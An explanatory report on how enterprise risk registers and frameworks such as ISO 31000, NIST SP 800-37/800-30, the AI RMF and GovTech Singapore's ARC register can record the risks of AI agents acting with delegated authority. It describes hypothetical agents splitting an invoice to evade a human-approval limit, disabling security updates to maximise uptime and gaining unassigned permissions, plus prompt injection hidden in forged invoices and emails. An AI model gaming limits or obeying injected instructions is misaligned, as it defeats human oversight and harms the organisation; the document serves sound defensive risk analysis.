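# Can enterprise risk registers capture the risks of AI agents that act with delegated authority?

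## What does a risk register record, and what is delegated authority for an AI agent?

A risk register is a record of the risks an organisation has identified, usually a table with one row for each risk. Each row records what might happen, an estimate of how likely it is and how much harm it would do, who is responsible for it, and what the organisation intends to do about it. Companies, government departments and charities keep registers in anything from a spreadsheet to specialised software. Boards and auditors read them to see what could go wrong and who is dealing with it.

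An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a given goal over several steps, which it chooses itself. Companies now let agents answer customers, change software, order goods and pay bills. To do these tasks, an agent needs access to the company's systems and some authority to use it. Delegating that authority creates a risk, which a company would usually record in its risk register. Whether a row in the register can describe this risk depends on what the row records and exactly what authority the company has delegated.

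### Risk and enterprise risk management

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, uses the same wording. Under this definition, a power cut is not a risk if it would not affect anyone's objectives. The effect can also be good, so a register can list opportunities as well as threats, though most entries concern harm.

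Large organisations have specialists for particular kinds of risk, such as lawyers, safety officers and security staff. Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's significant risks at the top level, as one portfolio. Its purpose is to protect the organisation's mission, finances and reputation, according to *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Seeing risks across departments lets senior leaders compare the risk of a lawsuit with that of a cyberattack and decide where to direct money and attention.

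Those leaders also set the risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the organisation is willing to take. Managers then turn it into narrower, measurable limits, which NIST calls risk tolerances. In NIST's email example, the appetite might be that email works for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance that no interruption lasts more than five minutes during core hours.

### The columns of NIST's model register

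The guide, which replaced a 2020 edition, contains a model register for cybersecurity risks with twelve columns. Organisations may add or omit columns. A companion volume, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), also recommends registers for privacy and supply-chain risks.

Each row begins with an ID number and a priority, which ranks the risk by number or as high, moderate or low. The description is a short account of what might happen. The category groups the risk with similar ones, which matters when someone compares registers from different departments.

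The next three columns hold the assessment. Likelihood is an estimate of the probability that the event will happen, and impact is an estimate of the consequences if it does. Both describe the risk as it stands, counting the safeguards already in place but not the further response that the row goes on to propose. The exposure rating combines the two. (ISO 31000 calls the combination the level of risk.) Where an organisation has figures, the calculation is a multiplication:

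exposure = probability of the event × total loss if it happens

A 10% chance of losing $1 million gives an exposure of $100,000. Every probability in the register must cover the same period, normally a year, so that readers can compare rows. Without figures, staff rate likelihood and impact with words such as "low" or "high" and use a grid to find the exposure. Quinn and colleagues prefer numbers where the data support them, but consider verbal ratings useful for a first assessment and for harms that are hard to price, such as a loss of trust.

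Three more columns describe the response: its type, its cost and what it consists of. For a threat, the NIST authors recognise four types.

- **Accept:** the risk is already within tolerance, and the organisation only goes on watching it.
- **Transfer:** another party, typically an insurer, takes on part of the consequences.
- **Mitigate:** the organisation applies controls that make the event rarer or less harmful.
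- **Avoid:** the organisation makes sure the event cannot happen, often by giving up the activity and its benefits.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a response. The basic template has no column for it, but an organisation that updates its register after acting can add one.

The last two columns record the risk owner, who is accountable for the risk and has the authority to manage it, and the status, which is the risk's current condition and any next steps.

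### What a complete description contains

Most of the work in filling in a row goes into the description, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a vague risk. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an entry that can't be analysed. In their improved version, a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods the data centre and damages several critical file servers, and the business loses revenue during the outage.

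A complete risk scenario has four parts: a source of uncertainty, any conditions that make the event possible or worse, the resources it affects, and the expected result. In another of the guide's examples, construction work (the source) cuts a fibre-optic cable that nobody had protected with conduit (the condition). The cut interrupts communications to the data centre (the resource), and the company's financial systems become unavailable (the result). When the source is a person who means harm, analysts describe a threat and the vulnerability it exploits, but the scenario has the same four parts.

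The register is meant to be short, so the supporting material goes into a separate risk detail record, linked to the risk's row. This record can hold the full scenario, the assumptions behind the estimates, the names of the people who took part in the decision, the dates of the last and next assessments, and the detailed response plan. An executive can then read the register in a few minutes, and an auditor who doubts a rating can look up where it came from.

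### From one system to the whole enterprise

In the NIST scheme, registers exist at three levels. Staff responsible for a single computer system record its risks. The organisation that runs the system, perhaps a division of a company, uses those entries to compile its own register, and the enterprise does the same with the registers of its divisions. At each step, risk officers combine similar risks, put the ratings on a common scale and decide which ones to report to the next level. The enterprise risk register covers every kind of risk, and senior leaders select its most significant entries for a shorter document, the risk profile.

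Rows change slightly by the time they reach the enterprise register. The model enterprise register splits impact into financial, reputational and mission impact, because the board has to weigh different kinds of impact against each other. One sample row covers the risk that retirements will leave the organisation short of staff. Its likelihood and exposure are both moderate, the response is better hiring and benefits, and the owner is a named person in human resources. A risk from an AI agent would go in the same list, in the same format.

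### What an agent is

Software has acted for companies for decades. A payroll program pays thousands of people a month without anyone approving each transfer, but a programmer fixed every step it takes. An AI agent starts from a goal instead of a fixed set of steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as able to achieve objectives that nobody has fully specified. It lists their usual parts as a language model, external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning procedure.

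These parts work in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to use one of them, for instance to look up an order. The software runs the tool and passes the result back, and the model uses it to select the next step. The loop continues until the model indicates that the task is finished or the software stops it. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

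The sequence of steps therefore does not exist until the agent has taken them, and it may differ each time. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, identical instructions can lead to different actions, partly because the model's output has a random element and partly because the material it reads will have changed.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

Delegated authority is the power to act for a person or organisation within stated limits. For example, a company's board lets the finance director sign contracts up to one sum and lets a clerk approve invoices up to a much smaller one. A written policy can state the limits for an employee, but for software, someone has to build them into the computer systems through credentials and permissions. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. The permissions attached to that identity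 determine which requests the system will carry out.

The tidiest arrangement is to give the agent its own identity. The company enters it in its access system much as it would a new employee, with a name, a key that no one else holds, and permissions suited to its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, along with a register of approved agents and a rule that systems refuse any agent or key not on it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agents and identity, takes the same view and adds that the agent's identity should be tied to that of the user or system operating it. The logs can then show which agent made a payment and for whom.

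Many agents instead work with authority borrowed from a user. In some cases, the user signs in and consents, and the system issues a token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each request. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for this, lets the token limit what the agent can do, for example by allowing it to read a calendar but not change it, and the agent never learns the user's password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, uses the phrase "on behalf of" for such cases. Other users give the agent their password or run it inside a personal account on a laptop. The agent then has every permission the user has, and its actions appear in the logs as the user's. NIST reports that this practice has quickly become common.

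Several agents may also share a service account, which belongs to programs rather than to a person. They often use a single key that stays valid for months. This is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. NIST objects that such a key does not prove who is using it, since any person or program that obtains it can make the same requests. These keys are also often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. If five agents share an account, a log that records only the account name cannot show which one acted.

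None of these three arrangements has become standard practice. The draft by Booth and colleagues consists largely of questions, including how to limit an agent to the minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. One company may well use all three arrangements at once, and a phrase such as "the agent has access to the finance system" does not show which one applies.

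### What an agent may do, can do and has been told to do

Even when an agent has its own identity, its permissions are usually wider than its task requires, because the people who set them up do not want it to stall halfway. The six agencies give a hypothetical example. A company gives an agent broad write access to its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover deletion as well as installation. The company intended the agent only to install patches, and the insider had no right to request anything else.

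An agent may also be able to do more than its assigned permissions allow. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a flaw in the software around it, or find a forgotten credential that still works, and so gain permissions that nobody gave it. The NIST post does not estimate how often this happens. The warning qualifies a statement by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that the privileges assigned to agents "directly determine the level of risk", which holds for agents that stay within those privileges. When an agent exceeds them, the risk also depends on how well everyone else's credentials are secured. For example, if an administrator's key is left in a shared folder, any agent that can read the folder could use it.

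A company has to establish three separate facts about any agent: the task someone gave it, the actions its permissions allow, and the actions it could bring about in practice. Only the permissions can be read directly from the company's access systems. The task is in an instruction, which may be loosely worded, and people have to test the agent to find out everything it could bring about.

### An agent that pays invoices

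Take an invented company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices as they arrive by email, looks up the matching order, checks that the goods have come, and submits the payment. It pays 2,000 invoices a day, every day, which makes 730,000 a year. It has its own identity and its own credential, and the payment system accepts any payment from it of up to $10,000. Larger invoices go to a member of staff. At 2,000 payments a day, its permissions therefore allow

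2,000 × $10,000 = $20 million of payments a day.

On an ordinary day the total is far lower, because most invoices are well below the limit.

The agent's task is to pay genuine invoices when they fall due. Its permissions allow it to send up to $10,000 to any bank account, whether or not an invoice exists. Its reach might extend further, for example if it can read a configuration file containing a key for raising the payment limit.

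A risk manager at this company might begin with fraud. One known technique is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. A forged invoice is a convenient place for such instructions. The finished row could look like this.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 14 |
| Priority | Moderate |
| Description | A fraudster emails forged invoices containing a prompt injection. The invoice agent, which reads an open mailbox and takes bank details from the invoice, pays them, and the company loses the money. |
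| Category | Access control |
| Likelihood | Moderate (25% in a year) |
| Impact | Moderate ($200,000) |
| Exposure rating | Moderate ($50,000 a year) |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $30,000 a year |
| Response description | Before the agent pays a bank account for the first time, a clerk telephones the supplier to confirm the details. |
| Risk owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Status | Open; telephone checks begin in January 2027, next review in March |

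The description has the four parts of a complete scenario: a source (the fraudster), conditions (the open mailbox and the agent's reliance on bank details from the invoice), a resource (the company's money) and a result (the loss of that money). The impact figure of $200,000 represents twenty payments at the full $10,000, and a quarter of that is the exposure of $50,000 a year.

The company can use similar arithmetic to choose its response. Suppose the finance department expects the telephone checks to cut the likelihood from 25% to 5%. The checks would then reduce exposure by $40,000 a year, at a cost of $30,000, and leave a residual exposure of $10,000 a year. The reasoning behind these estimates, including the assumption that staff would notice the fraud after twenty payments, belongs in the risk detail record.

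## Do ISO 31000 and the NIST frameworks have a place for an agent that pursues goals?

The sample row for the invoice agent describes a fraud, which starts with a person who wants the company's money. Risk managers have always recorded such people in their registers. An agent can also cause trouble when everyone involved is honest. Suppose an agent with instructions to pay genuine invoices on time receives a genuine one for $14,000, due tomorrow. The payment system refuses any payment from the agent above $10,000, and the member of staff who should handle this invoice is on holiday. The agent submits two payments of $7,000 instead, each of which is under the limit.

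The supplier receives exactly what the company owes, but the company's rule that a person looks at every large payment has stopped working, and nobody at the company knows. The next large invoice might be one a person would have refused. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because installing them requires a reboot. This is known as specification gaming, which means achieving a goal as worded while defeating its purpose.

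Staff usually look for risks using a framework's categories, and a risk that fits none of them may never reach the register. The split invoice is therefore a useful test of a framework. The frameworks that companies use most were all written before agents were common, and they differ considerably in how easily the split invoice fits their categories.

### ISO 31000

ISO 31000:2018 is a short set of guidelines for managing risks of any kind. It contains recommendations and no requirements, so a company cannot obtain a certificate for following it. The standard describes a risk in terms of four things:

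- **Risk source:** an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others.
- **Event:** an occurrence, or a change in a set of circumstances.
- **Consequence:** an outcome of the event that affects objectives.
- **Likelihood:** the chance of something happening.

The split invoice fits this chain easily. The source is the agent's goal of paying on time, combined with a limit that the payment system applies to each payment separately. The event is the pair of payments. The consequence is that $14,000 leaves the company without a human check, and the likelihood is the chance of this happening within a set period, such as a year. The definition does not require a risk source to have a motive, so a river that floods and a program that pursues a goal both qualify.

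Under the notes to the definitions, an event can also be something expected that does not happen, such as a review that staff never got to perform. An event can itself be a risk source. For example, if the agent remembers past tasks, a split that worked once could make the next one more likely.

The ISO 31000 process starts with scope, context and criteria, where the organisation decides which activities to examine and how much risk it will take. Staff then identify the risks, analyse them and evaluate them against the criteria before responding to them, which the standard calls treatment. Throughout, the organisation consults the people concerned and reviews, records and reports its results.

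For the invoice agent, one criterion might be that no supplier receives more than $10,000 in a week without a person's approval. The treatment could be to change the payment system so that it adds up each supplier's payments for the week before applying the limit. ISO 31000 also lists removing the risk source as a treatment option. The company could do this by letting the agent read invoices while a program with fixed steps makes the payments.

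ISO 31000 recommends that organisations document the risk management process and its outcomes, but it does not prescribe a register format or a scoring matrix. The familiar grids of likelihood and impact come from other sources, such as IEC 31010, a companion standard that catalogues assessment techniques. A company can therefore add columns for an agent's credential or permissions and still follow ISO 31000.

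This good fit proves little, because a vocabulary broad enough for floods, lawsuits and currency movements would also cover an agent. Identifying the risks is the hard part. Someone has to think of the split invoice before anyone can analyse it, and the standard gives only general advice on how to do so. It recommends considering causes, vulnerabilities, changes in circumstances and the limits of what the organisation knows. A team that has never seen an agent work around a payment limit could follow that advice carefully and still miss the risk.

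Two later standards deal specifically with AI. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds guidance for AI systems. Its annexes list objectives that an AI system may affect, such as safety and privacy, and common sources of risk, including the system's level of automation. The entry on automation might at least lead a team to ask what the invoice agent does when no person is available.

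ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for a company's system for managing AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. A certified company has to assess its AI risks, keep records of the results and justify its choice of controls. It also has to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society. This assessment can cover harms that a register of the company's own losses leaves out, such as harm to a small supplier whose genuine invoices the agent keeps rejecting. Neither standard deals specifically with language-model agents that hold credentials.

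### Two NIST frameworks called "RMF"

NIST has published two risk management frameworks, and people call both "the RMF". NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a 2025 announcement, lists them as separate documents. The older one, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), is a procedure for deciding whether a particular computer system may operate. US federal agencies must follow it, and some companies choose to. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

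SP 800-37 has seven steps:

1. **Prepare:** the organisation assigns roles and decides what belongs to the system.
2. **Categorise:** staff rate the harm that would follow if the system's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable.
3. **Select:** they choose controls, normally from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53.
4. **Implement:** they put the controls in place.
5. **Assess:** an assessor checks whether the controls work.
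6. **Authorise:** a senior official accepts the remaining risk and lets the system operate, or refuses.
7. **Monitor:** staff watch for changes in the system and its surroundings, and repeat earlier steps when a change matters.

The official's decision covers everything inside the authorisation boundary. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) defines this boundary as all the components the official is to authorise, excluding connected systems that have their own authorisation. Organisations have some freedom in drawing the boundary. According to a passage of SP 800-37 that Rise8's *Policy* reproduces, the components inside a boundary are generally under the same direct management.

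The boundary around the invoice agent contains the program that runs the agent's loop, along with the agent's credential and memory. The payment system is outside because it has its own authorisation. The language model is likely to be outside too, because it usually runs on a provider's computers, which the company does not manage. The official would then authorise only the software between the model that selects the payments and the system that makes them.

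SP 800-37 does have ways of dealing with this. An official can issue an authorisation to use an outside service, and the organisation can put controls on the connections. But the payment system's own authorisation may also need review, because the official who signed it probably assumed that its users were clerks, who could not submit 2,000 payments a day. Giving the agent an account changes the system's environment. The monitoring step should catch that change, but only if someone tells the people who monitor the payment system.

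### What a boundary means when the agent picks its tools

A boundary is a list of components. The list stays fixed for conventional software but may change for an agent. Booth and colleagues are considering the Model Context Protocol, among other standards, for NIST's project. This protocol gives models a uniform way to discover and connect to external tools. If an agent may use any tool it discovers, its components can differ from those the official authorised a day earlier.

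The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical failure. An organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it first goes into use. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent. Whoever rated the tool low-risk drew the boundary of the assessment too narrowly, judging the tool on its own when its risk depended on the agent that used it.

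To fix this, the agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, which the organisation checks regularly, and a central service that checks the agent's permission for every request. With both in place, the boundary again covers what the official thinks it covers. The organisation loses some of the flexibility for which it chose an agent, since a new tool has to wait for a review.

None of this would have caught the split invoice, because the agent used one approved tool twice, within its permissions. An assessor who tested the $10,000 limit by submitting a $14,000 payment would have seen the system refuse it and recorded that the control worked. SP 800-37 is good for establishing which components an organisation has accepted responsibility for, but weaker for identifying what an agent might do with components that all work properly.

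### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF deals more directly with behaviour. It divides four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into some seventy specific outcomes. It has no authorising official and no fixed boundary. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that make decisions influencing their surroundings, with varying levels of autonomy, so the invoice agent clearly qualifies.

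Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, and one of its outcomes is an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. Under Map, staff establish what a system is for and whom it affects. They would record that the agent exists to pay genuine invoices on time and that a person must approve large ones. Seeing the two statements together, somebody might notice that they can conflict.

The measure function covers testing and tracking. The company could run the agent on a copy of the payment system, give it a $14,000 invoice and leave the approver's queue unattended. If the agent split the invoice in three of fifty runs, the company would have identified the risk and made a rough first estimate of how often it arises. Under the manage function, staff decide how to respond to the results, and the organisation needs a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use.

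Under the Measure function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should document the risks that they cannot measure or choose not to. A row with no defensible likelihood can therefore stay in the register with a note explaining the gap. Without this option, someone might delete the row or make up a number.

Of the frameworks discussed so far, the AI RMF gives a team the best chance of finding the split invoice, because it directs attention to purpose and observed behaviour. But the team still has to think of testing the agent with the approver's queue left unattended, and the framework doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is tolerable.

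### Asset, user and threat source

SP 800-30 is more specific than any of these. It breaks a security risk into a threat source, which initiates a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes harm. Most organisations that use it sort threat sources into its four classes, so an analyst assessing a risk often decides the class first.

The invoice agent can fill several roles in this chain at once. It is an asset, because the company depends on it and a thief might want its credential. It is also a user, with an account in the payment system and permission to submit payments. When it splits an invoice, it is the threat source. A company could write an accurate row for each role and file the three rows under different categories. A director reading the register would then see a theft risk, an access risk and a payment risk, but nothing to show that all three concern the same agent.

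The classes are a bigger problem. An appendix to NIST's guide lists them as adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. Rolling Thunder Security gives examples of each, such as organised criminals for adversarial and mistaken deletions by authorised users for accidental. Most problems with the invoice agent fit one of these classes.

| Class | Usual source | A case involving the invoice agent |
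|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People who intend harm | A fraudster hides instructions in a forged invoice |
| Accidental | Authorised people who make mistakes | A clerk types the agent's payment limit with an extra zero |
| Structural | Equipment or software that fails | The agent's software crashes halfway through a batch |
| Environmental | Disasters and failures outside the organisation's control | A storm cuts power to the model provider |

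The split invoice has no obvious row in this table. The guide defines an adversary as an "individual, group, organization, or government" that does harm or intends to, and the agent is none of these. The accidental class is for people's errors, and the split was not an error in the usual sense. It was deliberate, but only in the sense that the agent selected it because it served the goal, which implies nothing about a mind. No equipment or software failed, since the payment system applied its limit as designed. The cause was also well within the company's control.

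The guide's general definition of a threat source has the same gap. It covers either an intent and method aimed at exploiting a vulnerability, or a situation that may exploit one accidentally. The agent fits neither category well, because it exploited a weakness, a limit that applied only to single payments, as a means to an end and without intending to harm anyone.

The definition of a threat is also hard to apply, because it refers to harm through *unauthorised* access, modification and the like. Both payments were authorised under the payment system's permissions. The split counts as a threat only if "authorised" refers to the task the company gave the agent, but most security staff use the word to refer to permissions.

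An analyst could put the risk in the nearest class, but that choice affects how they estimate its likelihood. According to the guide, analysts typically estimate the likelihood of adversarial threats from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. For other threats, they use historical evidence and other data. An agent installed last month has no long history, and asking about its intent would not help them estimate likelihood.

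The class also affects what people expect of a control. Adversaries respond to safeguards, which the guide calls threat shifting. A burglar who finds the door locked may wait, bring better tools, choose another house or try the window. A failing disk doesn't respond to safeguards. An agent with a goal can behave more like the burglar, although it means no harm. NIST's August post on agent identity describes agents that probe for and carry out several different paths to a goal. If the payment system begins to add up each supplier's payments over a week, the agent may send the second half of the split invoice eight days later. A company that had filed the split invoice as a software fault would probably close the row once the weekly total was in place.

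The gap is real but easy to fill, because NIST presents the four classes only as an example and organisations may use a different scheme. A company could add a fifth class for systems that take a harmful route to a goal someone gave them. Its procedure could require analysts to estimate the likelihood from tests of the agent and to assume that the agent may find a way round any single control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already have a similar category, goal misalignment, which they place under behaviour in a scheme that also covers privilege, design and configuration, structure and accountability. A company that combines the two schemes would need to distinguish two meanings of "structural". In SP 800-30 it refers to failures of equipment and software, while the agencies use it for risks that arise from connections between agents and tools.

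### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST is working on guidance for agents, most of it about identity and security controls. In February 2026 it asked for comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which drew the 600-odd responses mentioned earlier. The proposed project would produce a practice guide, with example systems built in NIST's laboratory from commercial products. The project covers agents inside an enterprise but not agents from untrusted outside sources. Its suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development, so a company with a payments agent would have to adapt the results.

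Later that month, NIST published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI. The announcement contained no standard, and its stated aims were wide adoption and American leadership as well as security.

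Progress since then has been slow. NIST published its post on identity in August and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. The abstract for a conference talk that Galluzzo was due to give on 10 November still described the practice project as planned.

The control overlays would be most directly relevant to SP 800-37. An overlay is a set of SP 800-53 controls selected and adapted for one kind of system, so each organisation would not have to work out its own list for agents. NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. DHInsights reported that NIST then expected to release a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

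On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both agent overlays as proposals. The only overlay text available was an annotated outline, dated January, for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or sorts data. The main change was the project's name, because an executive order of 29 September had instructed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Searches for the old name, COSAiS, and the new one may therefore find different pages about the same work.

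NIST is also extending its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to organising a security programme. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote a preliminary draft of an AI version, which was open for comment until the end of January 2026. Farmer and Abutouq point out in *Cyber AI Profiles*, a law firm commentary, that the draft urges organisations to keep inventories of their agents, keys and permissions. The inventory is the part of all this material that a risk manager could use straight away.

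### Extend the frameworks or replace them?

All of these projects build on existing frameworks, and NIST and the six cyber agencies defend that choice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to deal with agents within their established security frameworks rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software and face many of the same threats as other systems. NIST similarly argues that shared passwords, keys that never expire and overly broad access caused identity problems long before agents, and that the standards used to deal with those problems still apply.

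This argument is convincing for the fraud in the sample row. Criminals have long sent forged invoices, and a phone call to the supplier works whether a clerk or an agent was about to pay. The argument is less convincing for the split invoice, where the credentials were valid and the access was no broader than the company intended.

The agencies concede in their guidance that the relevant standards are immature, that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and that analysing a system component by component is insufficient. They recommend adding a method from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to find accidents that happen even though every part works. They do not conclude that organisations need a new framework.

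In STPA, analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each control action could lead to a loss. The action might be missing when needed, taken when it should not be, badly timed, or too long or too short. For the invoice agent, one control action is "submit payment". Analysts who ask when it should not be taken will fairly quickly reach the case where the payment is part of an invoice that needs approval. They have then found the split invoice without deciding whether the agent is an adversary or an accident, and they can enter it in an ordinary register. The method is laborious, and it becomes harder when nobody can list all the tools an agent might use.

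The opposing view appears mostly in readers' comments under NIST's August post, some of them from people with products to promote. One reader objects that access management can't simply be extended to agents, because they are probabilistic and because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argues that knowing who an agent is does not establish its authority for a particular action. He would check that authority before each action with serious consequences and block the action if the check fails. Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, calls for a new technical foundation, arguing that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever operates it and that these accumulate when agents from different organisations work together.

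The point about permissions is correct, as the split invoice illustrates, but it is just as true of people. A clerk with a $10,000 limit can split an invoice, and auditors have searched for split purchases for decades. Existing fraud controls already include the event, and only its source is new. The point about probability is weaker still, because risk management exists to deal with things that may or may not happen.

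A better argument for new rules is that an agent may lack the reasons most clerks have for not splitting invoices. A clerk usually understands what the limit is for, would feel uneasy about getting round it, and could lose her job. An agent may have been told only about the limit, and it handles 2,000 invoices a day. A company therefore cannot assume that an agent will split invoices as rarely as its clerks have. This is a reason to change how the company estimates and tests the risk, but it can do that within ISO 31000 or the AI RMF.

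A separate framework would also have drawbacks. If agent risks had their own list and scale, directors could no longer compare them with the company's other risks, as ERM is meant to let them do. Staff would have to decide whether a forged invoice with hidden instructions was an agent risk or a payment fraud, and some risks would end up on both lists or neither. A separate framework would also take time to develop. More than a year after proposing its overlays, NIST had no draft of one for agents, and an overlay is much smaller than a framework.

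On balance, the case for extending the frameworks is stronger, but some of their rules need to be rewritten, not just interpreted more broadly. The threat classes in SP 800-30 need an addition. Under SP 800-37, an organisation could make an agent's authorisation lapse whenever someone changes its model, permissions or list of approved tools, so that an official has to review it again. Forbes's check before each serious action could be added as an ordinary control, since the agencies recommend something similar.

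Even with those changes, a risk manager would still need to know what agents tend to do wrong. ISO 31000 and the AI RMF give a team a place to record the split invoice once somebody has thought of it, and STPA gives them a way to search for such failures. But a team with one agent and a few months' experience will miss failures that other companies have already seen.

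## What does a risk register written for AI agents contain?

A team in that position can start from a list that others have compiled. The Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, publishes one as part of its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks of AI agents and 88 controls for reducing them. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, explain the design and apply it to two hypothetical agents. Singapore's national guidance on agents refers readers to the framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. (TrustX has a framework that is also called ARC, by different authors.)

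GovTech's register is a reference list, not a record of one organisation's risks. Its rows have no scores for likelihood or impact, because both depend on what a particular agent does. A team building an agent picks out the rows that apply, scores them, sets aside those with low scores and adopts controls for the rest. The scored list looks much like an ordinary register, but the paper's examples have no columns for a risk owner or the cost of a response. A company would have to add both before entering a row in its enterprise register.

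### How GovTech builds a row

Every row starts with an element, the part or ability of the agent that gives rise to the risk. The twenty elements fall into three groups.

| Group | Elements | Risks in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Language model, tools, instructions, memory | 11 |
| Design | Connections between agents, roles and access controls, monitoring | 7 |
| Capabilities | Thirteen kinds of action, such as searching the internet, running code and making business transactions | 28 |

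A capability is an action that the agent can take by itself with the tools and permissions it has. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* explains that an agent with access to a terminal but no permission to run commands lacks the capability to run them. Khoo and colleagues chose to analyse capabilities instead of tools because tools change quickly and overlap. For example, several products search the web, and a single connector to GitHub, a service for storing code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and make its own.

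The next part of the row is the failure mode, or how the element goes wrong. GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* has examples of all three.

- **Agent failure:** the agent performs badly, behaves unreliably or pursues the wrong goal. A customer service agent refunds every complaint without checking it, because this raises its "resolution rate".
- **External manipulation:** an outsider tricks the agent. An email contains hidden instructions, and the agent that reads it forwards a month of messages to the attacker.
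- **Tool or resource malfunction:** something the agent relies on breaks or proves inadequate. A customer database keeps timing out, and a batch of transactions fails.

The last part is the hazard, which is the resulting harm. Four categories of hazard concern security: harm to data, applications, networks and access management. Five concern safety: illegal activity, discriminatory content, other inappropriate content, danger to users and misinformation.

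In the row on prompt injection through malicious websites, the element is internet and search access, the failure mode is external manipulation, and the result could be any of the nine hazards. Twenty elements and three failure modes make sixty possible pairs, though some are meaningless, such as instructions paired with tool malfunction. GovTech offers the scheme as an aid to brainstorming and warns against treating it as a strict classification.

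The split invoice is easier to place in this register than in NIST's four threat classes. The invoice agent has the capability to make business transactions, and splitting an invoice is an agent failure much like the indiscriminate refunds. The register has a row for agents that execute transactions outside their approval thresholds. Choosing a hazard is harder, because none of the nine categories is financial loss or the loss of a human check. Access management is probably the nearest, although the agent used only the access it had.

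*AGENTSAFE* (2025) contains a simpler "Agent Risk Register" that links each of a healthcare agent's capabilities to a risk, a category and an example scenario.

### Controls and residual risk

Each risk in the GovTech register comes with controls that make the failure rarer or limit the harm. The controls have three levels.

- **Cardinal (level 0):** the team must adopt the control as it stands.
- **Standard (level 1):** the team adopts the control or adapts it in a meaningful way.
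- **Best practice (level 2):** GovTech recommends the control for high-risk systems.

The row on misalignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its users or the organisation want, has controls at every level. *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, LatticeFlow AI's copy of the register with detailed guidance, lists five. The two cardinal controls are comparing several models before deployment and logging all the model's inputs and outputs. The two standard controls are human approval for high-impact actions and automatic alerts when the agent's behaviour drifts. The best-practice control is reading the model's system card, in which its developer describes tests and known limitations.

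The register also has four controls for transactions. A company can require the user to confirm each transaction, or limit the agent to proposing payments that a separate program executes. It can also ask for confirmation through another channel when a payment looks risky, and run fraud detection on the agent's proposals. None of these controls is cardinal. A cardinal control elsewhere in the register requires human confirmation for high-impact or irreversible tool actions, but someone has to decide whether a $7,000 payment counts as high-impact.

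How a company adapts a control can matter as much as the control's level. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* gives an example in which a manager approves transactions above $1,000 and a director approves those above $10,000, while lower-risk actions go through automatically. If the company applies these limits to single transactions, an agent could get round them the same way the invoice agent got round its limit.

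Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk even after a team has applied several controls. For example, a filter trained on past prompt injections may miss a new kind. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the team has to take further measures, which need not be technical.

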